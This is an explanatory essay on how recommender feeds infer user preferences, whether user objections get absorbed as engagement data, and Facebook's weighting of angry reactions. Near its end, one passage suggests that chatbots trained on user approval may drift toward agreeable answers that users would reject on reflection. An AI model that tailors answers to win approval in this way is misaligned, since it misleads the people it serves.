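# How personalisation systems model user preferences and which user responses they cannot absorb

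## How a recommender works out what a user wants

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. Such systems pick the videos on TikTok and YouTube, the posts on Facebook, X and LinkedIn, and the films on the Netflix home page. Each has an objective, the quantity its designers set it to increase. For a large feed, the objective is usually some form of predicted engagement, which means any activity the platform can measure, such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits.

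Users seldom tell a feed what they want. The recommender estimates it from their behaviour, shows them something, and revises the estimate after they react. Complaining, ignoring a post and quitting in anger are also behaviour, so people dispute whether a recommender can treat opposition as more data and carry on as before. The answer depends largely on how the recommender works.

### From a pile of posts to a ranked list

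Large feeds work in broadly similar ways. Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), sets out four steps. First, the software gathers posts from the user's friends, groups and followed Pages. It then collects signals about each post, such as who wrote it and how often the user has interacted with that person, and a lightweight model narrows the selection to about 500 posts. Heavier models predict how the user will respond to each remaining post. Finally, the software combines the predictions into a score for each post and uses the scores to order the feed.

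X's feed has the same basic structure. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code the company released in 2025, working backwards from the finished timeline to the components that produce it. They found that the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts, and discards any older than 48 hours. A model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each remaining post. Finally, the software applies more filters and adds advertisements.

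Recommenders work in stages to limit computation. In Facebook (2021), the company's engineers report a load of more than 1,000 posts per user per day, for over two billion users. No detailed model can score all of those posts in the moment between a user opening the app and seeing a feed. A simpler model therefore makes the first cut, and the posts it drops never reach the detailed one.

As the user scrolls, the system adds their reactions to the log, which engineers use to train the next version of the models.

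### Tastes as positions on a map

The prediction step is the hard one, and the easiest way into it is a method from the era of star ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explained the approach behind their winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a public competition to predict how viewers would rate films. Picture a table with a row for every viewer and a column for every film. Nearly all the cells are empty, because nobody has rated more than a sliver of the catalogue. Matrix factorisation fills the gaps by giving each viewer and each film a short list of numbers, a vector, and then computing

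predicted rating = user vector · item vector

The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

Koren and his co-authors illustrate the method with a two-dimensional map of films and a fictitious viewer called Gus. One axis runs from films geared toward women to films geared toward men, and the other from escapist to serious. If we invent coordinates for the map, Gus might sit at (1, −1), toward the male-oriented and escapist corner, with *Dumb and Dumber* nearby at (0.6, −0.9), *The Color Purple* far away at (−0.7, 0.8), and *Braveheart* at (0.9, 0.9). The dot products of Gus's coordinates with those of the three films are 1.5, −1.5 and 0. If these are read as stars above or below each film's average rating, Gus should love *Dumb and Dumber*, hate *The Color Purple* and find *Braveheart* about average.

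In practice, a program learns the map from ratings. It starts with arbitrary positions, predicts a rating it already has, and measures the error. It then moves the user's and the film's vectors a little in the direction that shrinks the error. Say that Gus gives *Braveheart* one star more than its average. The program predicted a difference of 0, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.1, Gus moves to (1.09, −0.91) and *Braveheart* to (1.0, 0.8), and the prediction for that pair rises from 0 to about 0.36. Moving the film also slightly changes its predictions for every other viewer. The program repeats this over millions of ratings, with a penalty on large numbers that keeps it from fitting noise in the data.

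Much of any rating has nothing to do with taste, so the model estimates that part separately. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below average, the model's starting guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. The model's axes have no labels, so people have to interpret them. Koren and colleagues read the strongest axis in the Netflix data as running from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious dramas with strong female leads. A viewer's vector reflects the pattern of their ratings but not the reasons for them, so a low rating given out of boredom moves it the same way as one given on principle.

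### Behaviour in place of ratings

Explicit feedback is an action that the user offers as a statement of preference, such as a star rating, a like or a click on "Not interested". People offer little of it. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference, though the user may not have meant it as one, such as watching a video to the end. Koren and his co-authors listed purchases, browsing, search patterns and even mouse movements as examples. They cautioned that this evidence supports only a rough guess of "probably likes the product" or "probably not interested", and that a single event may have causes unrelated to taste. They therefore proposed attaching a confidence to each observation and raising it when the behaviour is repeated.

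Current feeds rely heavily on evidence that users leave without stating a preference. The signals Meta lists for Facebook include how many seconds a user spent on status updates over 14 days and how many times the user scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the last week. For posts from accounts the user does not follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* adds predictions of how long the user will look and whether they will take a screenshot.

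The bigger change since 2009 is in how models use a user's past. Matrix factorisation reduces a history to one point on a map. Several of the largest platforms now give the model the history itself, in order. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that handles most of LinkedIn's feed traffic. It takes as input up to 1,000 recent posts from a member's feed, along with the member's response to each. A transformer, the type of neural network that underlies chatbots, processes this sequence and predicts how the member will respond to each candidate post. The engineers could drop about 80% of the previous ranker's input features. In live tests against that ranker, time spent rose by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares together rose by 3.52%. The gains were largest among the most active members, while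 new members showed no significant change, as one would expect of a method that relies on history.

*Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model deployed on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese short-video app. The model uses up to 10,000 of a user's past interactions to estimate, among other things, the chance that the user will finish a given video.

X still uses dot products to find posts by strangers. According to the notes to its published code (X, 2026), one neural network turns the user's history into a vector, another turns each post into a vector, and the software fetches the posts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the user's. This is the same formula as in matrix factorisation, but with better vectors. YouTube has moved away from this method for part of its service. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which every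 video has a short code, derived from its content and from the other videos people watch with it. An adapted language model receives a user's watch history and generates the codes of videos that the user is likely to engage with next. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranker at Netflix that is also built on a language model.

Companies tend to replace their recommenders one part at a time. *TGR* (2026) makes it a design rule that each new generative model take over one stage of the pipeline, behind the existing safety and business filters. The newest technique doesn't always perform best. LinkedIn's engineers first tried describing posts to a language model in plain text and asking it whether the member would click, but this never beat the existing ranker online, partly because the strength of a tie between two people is hard to express in a prompt.

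### The ranking score

Whatever model produces them, the predictions are separate numbers: a chance of a like, a chance of a comment, a chance of a report. A feed needs one number per post. Facebook in 2021, X in 2026 and LinkedIn in 2026 all describe the same solution, a weighted sum over the possible actions:

score = Σ weight × predicted probability

X's notes list fifteen actions. Most are favourable or neutral, such as liking, replying, reposting, expanding a photo or dwelling on the post. The four unfavourable ones are pressing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. According to X, blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights and lower a post's ranking.

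This example uses invented weights to show the effect the sum can have. Post A is a neighbour's photograph of her garden, and Post B is a taunt about local politics, the kind this user tends to answer angrily.

| Action | Weight | Chance for A | Adds to A | Chance for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Share | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
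| Report | −20 | 0.001 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| **Score** | | | **0.39** | | **0.95** |

The user is four times as likely to like the garden, and twenty times as likely to report the taunt. The taunt still ranks first by a wide margin because of the comment term, which counts hostile and warm comments equally. The order flips if the designers set the weight on comments below about 3.7 or the weight on reports below about −50. Either change reflects a different decision about what to reward, while the user and the accuracy of the predictions stay the same.

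Outsiders can rarely check those decisions. The code X released in 2025 contains 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, and X did not release the values it uses. Bekavac and Mayer write that the code shows which engagement types the system predicts, "but not which of them it rewards". X disclosed more in its 2023 release, whose documentation gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like.

### What people do and what they say

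The garden and taunt examples also show the difference between revealed and stated preferences. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what they do. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. The commenter's behaviour favours the taunt, but the same person might well say no if a survey asked whether the taunt was worth their time.

Facebook's engineers describe a like as an observable sign that a post has value for someone. They also say that the company surveys people about which interactions they find meaningful, and uses the answers to decide how much each prediction should count. A user's behaviour therefore changes the probabilities in that user's scores almost at once. Survey answers change the weights, but only when the company asks the question and acts on the reply.

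Explicit feedback is both a statement of what the user wants and a behaviour that the system can predict. When someone presses "Show less" on Facebook, Meta says that it temporarily lowers the score of that post and others like it. For recommended posts, Meta also lists among its predictions how likely the user is to click the "X" on a post. Chatbots have a rough counterpart in the reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate an answer.

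### The feed makes its own training data

Engineers train a ranker on a log that is odd evidence of taste. LinkedIn's training examples are impressions, or posts that the feed displayed, together with whatever the member did next. The engineers keep only a random tenth of the impressions that drew no click. They update the ranking models every day on the newest interactions, and Hertel and colleagues report that in early tests, updating the new model daily brought gains beyond those in the headline figures.

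Today's ranking therefore determines what tomorrow's model can learn. If the feed guesses that a member cares about management advice and shows little else, the log will fill with reactions to management advice. If the member also likes marine biology, that interest stays invisible unless another part of the system happens to show them a marine biologist. The log alone is not enough to determine whether a member is uninterested in a subject or has never been shown it. A feed can limit this bias by deliberately mixing in unfamiliar material, and a user can limit it by searching or following someone new.

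*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this loop adapts to a user's interest. It used a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the platform shows them. Between June and August 2024, the researchers ran 42 automated accounts, most for about a week and roughly 3,000 videos. Each account was assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to judge whether it matched the account's interest. If it did, the account liked the video, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the account moved on after 5 to 10% of the running time.

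The researchers then used a statistical method that detects abrupt changes to find when each feed began to shift towards the account's interests. On average, this happened after about 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for the accounts with both interests. Most feeds had shifted within 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of viewing. Over the whole run, videos matching the account's interests made up 67.4% of the feed for gaming accounts, 52.3% for food accounts and 67.2% for mixed accounts. By comparison, food made up only 2 to 4% of the videos in the first five gaming runs.

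The more matching videos an account received, the fewer new hashtags it came across, with a correlation of −0.92 among gaming accounts. Even the most heavily tilted group, though, kept getting about a third of its videos from outside its interest. The mixed accounts responded to gaming and food in exactly the same way, yet in a model fitted to their feeds, the long-run share was 49% for gaming and 18% for food. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming videos may be more plentiful, draw more engagement, or be easier to classify. Any of these would mean that a feed reflects the platform's supply of videos and its software as well as the user's interests.

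These speeds are probably close to the fastest TikTok's system could reach at the time, because no person likes, rewatches and follows so consistently. The accounts also sent explicit and implicit signals together, so the experiment does not show how fast watching alone would have changed the feed. The researchers had no neutral account for comparison, because TikTok detected and removed the ones they tried. The audit does show that a clear signal can reshape a feed in a single evening.

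### Recorded, honoured, absorbed

People often speak of a platform "listening" to its users, a word that covers several things that don't always happen together. A response is *recorded* when it leaves data that the system can use. It is *honoured* when the system does what the user meant by it. It is *absorbed* when the system records it and uses it to pursue its existing objective, whether or not the system also honours it.

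When a user of X blocks an author, X honours the block by filtering that author's posts out of the user's feed, as the user wanted. X also records the block. Its ranking model predicts the chance that a user will block an author, so it must learn from past blocks, which help it choose posts that people will tolerate. The same click is therefore recorded, honoured and absorbed, and the user may have no complaint. When a user leaves an angry comment under a taunting post, the feed records the comment and absorbs it as evidence that such posts draw comments from this person, who didn't mean it that way. A system may also honour a request for a while and then stop. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found this with many TikTok accounts that stopped signalling disinterest in a topic.

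Once logged, a user's reactions change the predicted probabilities in the ranking formula. They can change every probability in the sum without changing the objective, which is defined by the weights and the list of actions that the designers chose to predict.

A response can escape absorption by leaving no usable data, or by forcing a change in the system's objective or in where the system may operate. Leaving no data is hard for anyone who keeps scrolling, since skipping a post also produces data, but a complaint made to a friend in person leaves none. A company that cuts the weight on comments after an outcry has changed its ranking objective. It may have done so because its analysts expect calmer users to stay longer. In that case its commercial aim is unchanged, and whether the outcry was absorbed can depend on which of the two aims is meant. Limits on where the system may operate tend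 to come from outside the company. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed ordered without a profile of the user, such as by time of posting. The ranking weights may stay the same, but they no longer determine what comes first for a user who picks that feed.

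## The dispute over whether dissent can be absorbed

Long before recommendation feeds existed, social theorists feared that a powerful institution could tolerate its critics, borrow from them and become stronger. Some writers now say much the same of systems that profile people, and many recommender researchers reply that such systems ought to take in objections. Others doubt that anyone can tell from behaviour what a user wants, which is a problem for both sides. Meanwhile, field researchers keep finding users who get the results they want from these systems.

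### The absorption thesis

Herbert Marcuse's essay *Repressive Tolerance* (1965) is an early and influential version of the argument that dissent can be absorbed. Marcuse, a German-American philosopher whom many student radicals admired, argued that when citizens of rich democracies such as the United States vote, write to their senators or march peacefully, they testify that their country is free, and that this strengthens the government whether or not it gives way. In his view it seldom has to give way, because wealth and control of the media are so unequal that debate is biased from the start. If a magazine printed a favourable and a critical report on the FBI side by side, he thought the favourable one would probably win, because readers already think well of the bureau.

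He did not think all opposition futile. He saw civil liberties as a precondition for effective opposition, and wrote that boycotts and small-scale refusals to take part "may perhaps prepare the ground". He proposed withdrawing tolerance from right-wing movements, but one can accept his diagnosis without accepting that remedy.

Marcuse said little about how institutions use what their critics tell them. The sociologists Boltanski and Chiapello (2006) give a history of this in *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, an article summarising their 1999 book. They start from the idea that employers must give people a reason to commit themselves to work that will make few of them rich. Employers take much of that justification from capitalism's critics. In France around 1968, these critics made two kinds of complaint. "Social criticism" attacked poverty, inequality and exploitation, while "artistic criticism"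 attacked hierarchy, standardisation and the lack of personal freedom.

Until about 1973, employers answered the social criticism by signing agreements that raised the lowest wages, narrowed pay gaps and made jobs more secure. This was expensive, and the unrest continued. From about 1975 they turned to the artistic criticism and offered autonomous teams and flexible hours. They also broke up large firms into networks of small units, subcontractors and temporary workers. Many of the former critics liked the new arrangements, and the unions, which were organised like the large integrated firm, no longer knew where to apply pressure. The share of income going to profits began to rise again.

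Boltanski and Chiapello's main evidence is a comparison of about 50 French management texts from the 1960s with about 50 from the 1990s. Occurrences of words associated with networks and projects rose from 1,114 to 3,996. This is good evidence that consultants changed what they told managers, but weaker evidence that criticism caused the change, since the oil shock and new technology arrived in the same years.

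In *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013), the legal scholar Rouvroy and the philosopher Berns extend this worry to data. They use "algorithmic governmentality" to mean steering people by collecting traces of what they do, finding correlations in those traces, and adjusting each person's surroundings to the behaviour the correlations predict. Marcuse's protesters made arguments that somebody had to hear, whereas a profiling system uses fragments such as a click or a pause, without people ever being asked to describe themselves or what they might become. When a prediction is wrong, the error is "immediately re-ingested" to refine the profile.

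Their example is a traveller who finds a €180 fare, thinks it too high and looks for a cheaper one elsewhere. When she comes back, the price is €230. The airline's software has treated her search as a sign that she badly needs the flight, so her reluctance to pay has raised the price. They don't name an airline or report a test, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

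In a companion chapter, *The end(s) of critique* (2013), Rouvroy contrasts profiling with a court, which calls people to account for themselves. The court process is slow and inefficient, but the delay gives people time to form reasons and contest the rule itself.

Applied to a feed, the absorption thesis runs like this:

1. A recommender acts on traces of behaviour and not on the reasons behind it.
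2. Opposition that users express on the platform leaves such traces.
3. The recommender uses them to predict behaviour better, in pursuit of the same objective.
4. Therefore, opposition expressed on the platform cannot threaten the objective, and helps the system to meet it.

Marcuse would add that visible complaint makes the company look open, and Boltanski and Chiapello that it gives managers ideas.

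### Absorption as good engineering

Many recommender researchers would accept the first three of those statements as fair descriptions of current feeds, and would see a problem they can fix. In *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate*, Smith, Jayne and Burke (2022) discuss the #RIPTwitter and #RIPInstagram protests, which followed the two companies' moves from chronological to personalised feeds. They attribute such hostility mainly to the unintended results of design decisions. Engineers can therefore reduce it by studying real users, explaining how ranking works and giving people more control. Companies have their own reason to do so, because users who hate a feed may leave it.

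*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, argues for a broader aim: recommenders should enact the values of the people and societies they serve. It lists several missing pieces, including controls that people will actually use, feedback other than behaviour, and ways to optimise for long-term outcomes.

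The responsiveness view, as it might be called, holds that feeds can honour more and more of what users ask for. Its first premise is that users object largely because the system has misread them or because its designers rewarded the wrong thing, and that better signals can correct both faults. Its second is that honouring objections tends to keep users, which gives companies an incentive to collect those signals and act on them.

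The best evidence for the second premise is in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop of 18 people from industry and academia. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than among users without the change. Facebook ran the reverse experiment, removing some quality measures from the content ranking for a random group of users. The group was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

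Objections can also lead to a feed that users themselves rate more highly. According to a 2022 Facebook analysis, the company used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike, and included the prediction in the ranking. Ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%.

These signals are still crude. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual posts, but few users see one, so a model has to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Most of the platforms said that only a few percent of their users use any ranking control apart from "follow". Stray and colleagues also warn that placebo controls, which do nothing, may make users more satisfied too.

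A defender of the absorption thesis will point out that the YouTube and Facebook results measure success by platform use. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of company objectives, which help locate the disagreement. The lowest level consists of the predictions and weights in the ranking formula. Above it are the measures that decide whether a new feature launches after a week or two of testing, then the goals that teams pursue over six to twelve months, and finally company-wide goals such as daily users and revenue. YouTube changed the lowest level in 2012, when it stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run, which served the company-wide goals.

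The criticism still applies. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises work on "long-term value" in recommenders for mostly measuring it by retention or sustained engagement. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) wanted feeds to take account of what they say they want, but thought platforms would need an incentive to build such feeds.

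A feed ranked by users' stated values would look very different from today's. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which people set controls for the values they wanted their Twitter feeds to reflect, and software reordered the posts accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's τ between the old and new orders was 0.06, on a measure where 1 means identical orders and values close to 0 mean unrelated ones. So there is plenty of room for improvement, but it is hard to believe that a company could reorder its feeds that thoroughly without ever losing engagement.

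Some researchers would go beyond improving the signals. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) recommends treating the user as a co-designer rather than a target of optimisation. This would give users a say in the objective itself, which a survey about a single post cannot do.

### When more use means less welfare

Both camps assume that a recommender can be built to learn what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question this for any system that learns from behaviour alone. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. An attentive host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

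Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and treats the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user moves through a series of items, such as videos. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the deliberate self while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the deliberate self still wants more.
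- *p* is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. The authors call this quality "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While the deliberate self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* from each video, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. Then the deliberate self has had enough, but the user cannot leave until a video fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives

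expected length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected welfare is negative, the deliberate self foresees this and does not open the app at all.

In this example, a worthwhile video is worth 2, and the time it takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its selection of videos.

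| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish than that | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce visits of eight videos, but one leaves the user better off than before and the other leaves them much worse off. A company that sees only the length of visits cannot tell which of the two it is running. If it keeps whichever change makes visits longest, it will choose the feed that produces visits of ten videos and leaves the user with zero welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the feed that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero welfare.

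The platform in the model fails even though its only goal is to make its users happy, because it is built on the assumption that people choose what they want. A browser plug-in written on the user's behalf would fail for the same reason if it learned only from what the user does.

The argument is a proof about an imagined user and does not show how much real scrolling resembles the worst rows of the table. It also assumes that the deliberate self is the one to trust, though people sometimes enjoy things they planned to avoid. Moreishness is not always bad, either. In another version of the model, more moreish videos are also more valuable, and engagement and welfare can rise together up to a point.

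However, the model challenges the idea that a system benefits from every mistake, because a feed can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what the person wants. The model also supports part of the responsiveness view, since even a small amount of other evidence, such as survey answers, could help distinguish the two eight-video feeds.

### Leaving and complaining

The user who quits in the last row has taken what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Customers or members can leave (exit), or they can complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Managers can easily count exits, but they learn little about why people left. Voice can convey reasons, but it takes effort and depends on someone with power paying attention. The two also interfere with each other. If the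 people who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses its best critics.

Users in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues can leave but cannot complain. In Hirschman's terms, they have exit but no voice. The company sees their visits grow longer before they leave. Real users can complain, but Hirschman's distinction is harder to apply to a feed, because the ranking formula counts a furious comment as continued use even though readers recognise it as a complaint. Someone who wants to be heard as a critic may have to speak out elsewhere, such as in a newspaper, in court or on the street.

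### Resistance with results

In *Algorithms of Resistance* (2024), the media scholars Tiziano Bonini and Emiliano Treré draw on fieldwork among food-delivery couriers, people who trade likes and comments on Instagram, and political activists. They argue that people learn how an algorithm treats them, share what they learn and use that knowledge for their own purposes, though the platforms remain far more powerful. The system's control is incomplete because people who know that a ranking responds to behaviour can change how they behave to alter the result, and some succeed.

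*Exploring Algorithmic Resistance and Breaching* (Zenkl, 2024) reviews studies in this tradition of people who game rankings, feed systems misleading data, refuse to use them or ridicule the software that manages them at work. Drawing on earlier research on peasants and the urban poor, Zenkl holds that resistance need not be public, organised or even deliberate. This matters because many people do not know an algorithm is involved. In one Norwegian survey he cites, 61% of the population had little or no awareness of algorithms. Researchers who study only declared resisters will therefore miss most of what ordinary users do.

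The drawback of defining resistance so broadly is that it groups ridiculing a scheduling app with getting a better shift, which are different achievements. Zhou, Hu and Luo (2025), in *Decomposing User Resistance to Algorithms on Social Media*, interviewed 45 users and distinguished what people resist, how they resist and why. Whether dissent can be absorbed depends on a separate question, which is whether the resistance works. If every small workaround counts as successful resistance, no evidence could show that users are powerless.

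Some protests have worked. In 2020, thousands of people in Britain demonstrated against an algorithm used to set grades for school leavers whose exams had been cancelled, and the government dropped the algorithm's results within days. Smith and colleagues mention this protest alongside #RIPTwitter and #RIPInstagram, but Twitter and Instagram kept their ranked feeds. The pupils were complaining to a government answerable to voters. The grading algorithm also could not use their anger as data, whereas Twitter can treat a protest hashtag like any other popular topic.

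### Does the absorption thesis survive?

The thesis wrongly infers from a system's use of a response that the response is harmless to it. A user who blocks an author on X loses nothing when X also learns from the block. Records of users' responses can even help a company's opponents. Meta found in 2021 that only 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The finding later appeared in a lawsuit that Massachusetts brought against the company, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so users' behaviour became evidence about Meta's design choices.

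Defenders can reply that the block is too easy a case. The user objected to an author, and X provides a button for that. Someone who objects to having a feed chosen by predicted engagement has no such button, and anything they click will go into the predictions. This reply seems right, and it usefully narrows the thesis. Platforms can satisfy many complaints about what a feed shows without giving anything up, but complaints about how it chooses are much harder to express in a form the system can act on.

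A more serious worry is that nothing could refute the thesis. If a company ignores a protest, the protest was powerless. If the company gives in, it has co-opted the protesters, and if a law forces it to change, the law makes the rest of its business look legitimate. Because the thesis can explain every possible outcome, it gives no reason to expect one rather than another. This objection applies especially to Marcuse, who held that any improvement achieved by normal means would probably serve the interests already in control, and that the people who think otherwise have been indoctrinated.

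Boltanski and Chiapello give the best answer, accepting that some concessions are real. They describe social life as a series of tests that decide who gets what, such as exams, job interviews and wage negotiations. Criticism can make a test stricter, as the French wage agreements after 1968 did, so that people who benefited from its unfairness lose their advantage. But the powerful can also respond by moving their activity to where the test does not apply, as when firms moved work to subcontractors. Only this second response leaves critics without a test to appeal to.

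This makes the thesis testable, if its defenders say in advance what to measure and for how long. Otherwise they can always claim that the workaround is still coming. For a feed, a fair test is whether users' objections ever lead a company to give up something it values, such as time spent on the feed, and whether the loss lasts. If that happens regularly, the thesis is wrong. The other writers also leave room for exceptions. Marcuse allowed for boycotts, Rouvroy looks to the courts, and Rouvroy and Berns deny that people are totally in the grip of such systems. Their arguments therefore don't depend on the claim that no dissent can escape, and the British grades protest counts against that claim. It remains plausible that dissent expressed through a feed's own buttons and comment boxes seldom changes the feed's objective, and evidence can settle whether it does.

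### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Feeds record almost everything and honour what costs the company little. Objectives change only under outside pressure, and workarounds follow. | Companies accept lasting losses because users objected. |
| Responsiveness | Feeds honour more objections as signals improve, and designers adjust the weights to fit. | Companies have good signals and leave them unused when they would reduce engagement. |
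| Inconsistent preferences | Feeds that learn from behaviour misread people even when the company means well. | People who are led to use a feed more are reliably glad of it afterwards. |
| Resistance | Users who understand a system and act together change what it does. | Their tactics make no difference to what they see or earn. |

All four views are compatible with a feed that treats an angry comment as a sign of interest. They differ over whether the company will correct the error once it knows about it. A request to stop is a clearer test of responsiveness, because the user has said what they want and the system only has to comply. The resistance view predicts that strategic clicking and coordinated campaigns will produce real gains, while the absorption thesis predicts that these gains will fade as engineers learn to recognise the pattern.

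The absorption theorists disagree about a legal right to refuse profiling. Rouvroy's defence of the courts suggests that such a right could work even though a button does not. Boltanski and Chiapello's history suggests that companies will comply and then work around it, perhaps by offering an unprofiled feed that few people find or enjoy. As for quitting, the model of Kleinberg and colleagues implies that some of the heaviest users would be better off using the feed less.

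The same disagreement arises over chatbots trained on users' approval. According to the absorption thesis, users' objections will make a chatbot's answers more agreeable as long as approval remains the objective. The two-selves model suggests that users will approve in the moment of answers they would reject on reflection. The responsiveness view suggests that developers can fix this by asking users for their opinion later.

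## Angry reactions and other objections counted as engagement

Facebook is the best-documented case of a company discovering that its feed promoted posts people objected to. Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Journalists have used them to trace what the company counted as engagement, what its researchers noticed and what it was willing to change.

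### Five points for any reaction

In 2016, Facebook added five icons to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, its ranking formula counted each as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarised the Washington Post's reporting on the documents, the company reasoned that users who took the extra step of choosing an icon had found the post more striking. One employee asked whether the weighting would raise the ratio of controversial to agreeable posts in the feed.

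A larger change followed. Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In January 2018, the company reorganised the feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports that staff put the first version together in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful, combined the answers with results from earlier experiments, and settled on a scale of points:

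| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction icon, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols, so a five-word insult earned as many points as a five-word message of condolence. The company could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that there is no mention in the document of asking people about the content of posts or comments.

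In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 remarks that white people supposedly tend to make. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the list drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for writing it. If all those comments were long enough and came from strangers, they were worth 144,000 points (16,000 × 30 × 0.3). A post would need 480,000 likes from strangers to earn as many.

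BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a stake in the matter. But Facebook's researchers were finding the same thing. In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", one of them reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the problem extended to other popular publishers. Political parties also adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative as a result.

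Many ordinary users also told Facebook that their feeds had got worse when it surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018. But the change was succeeding by the company's own measures. In tests that August, it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. The comment count included the objections that people typed under posts.

### From five points to zero

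Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in steps. It fell to four likes in 2018, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, and later to 1.5. In September 2020, Facebook told staff that the weight would go to zero around the start of October. Accounts differ on how the other reactions were weighted in the meantime. According to Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, only the angry reaction lost weight in 2018, whereas Metz cites a note from December 2019, when all the reactions still carried the same weight.

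Techdirt mainly objects that headlines about "five points for anger" made it look as if Facebook had singled out anger for a bonus, when love and haha earned the same five points. The correction is fair. Facebook's mistake was to use a formula that treated any strong response as a good sign. Nieman Lab notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had acknowledged that people could use reactions to show dislike. While the angry reaction had a positive weight, anyone who used it to show dislike raised the score of posts like the one they disliked.

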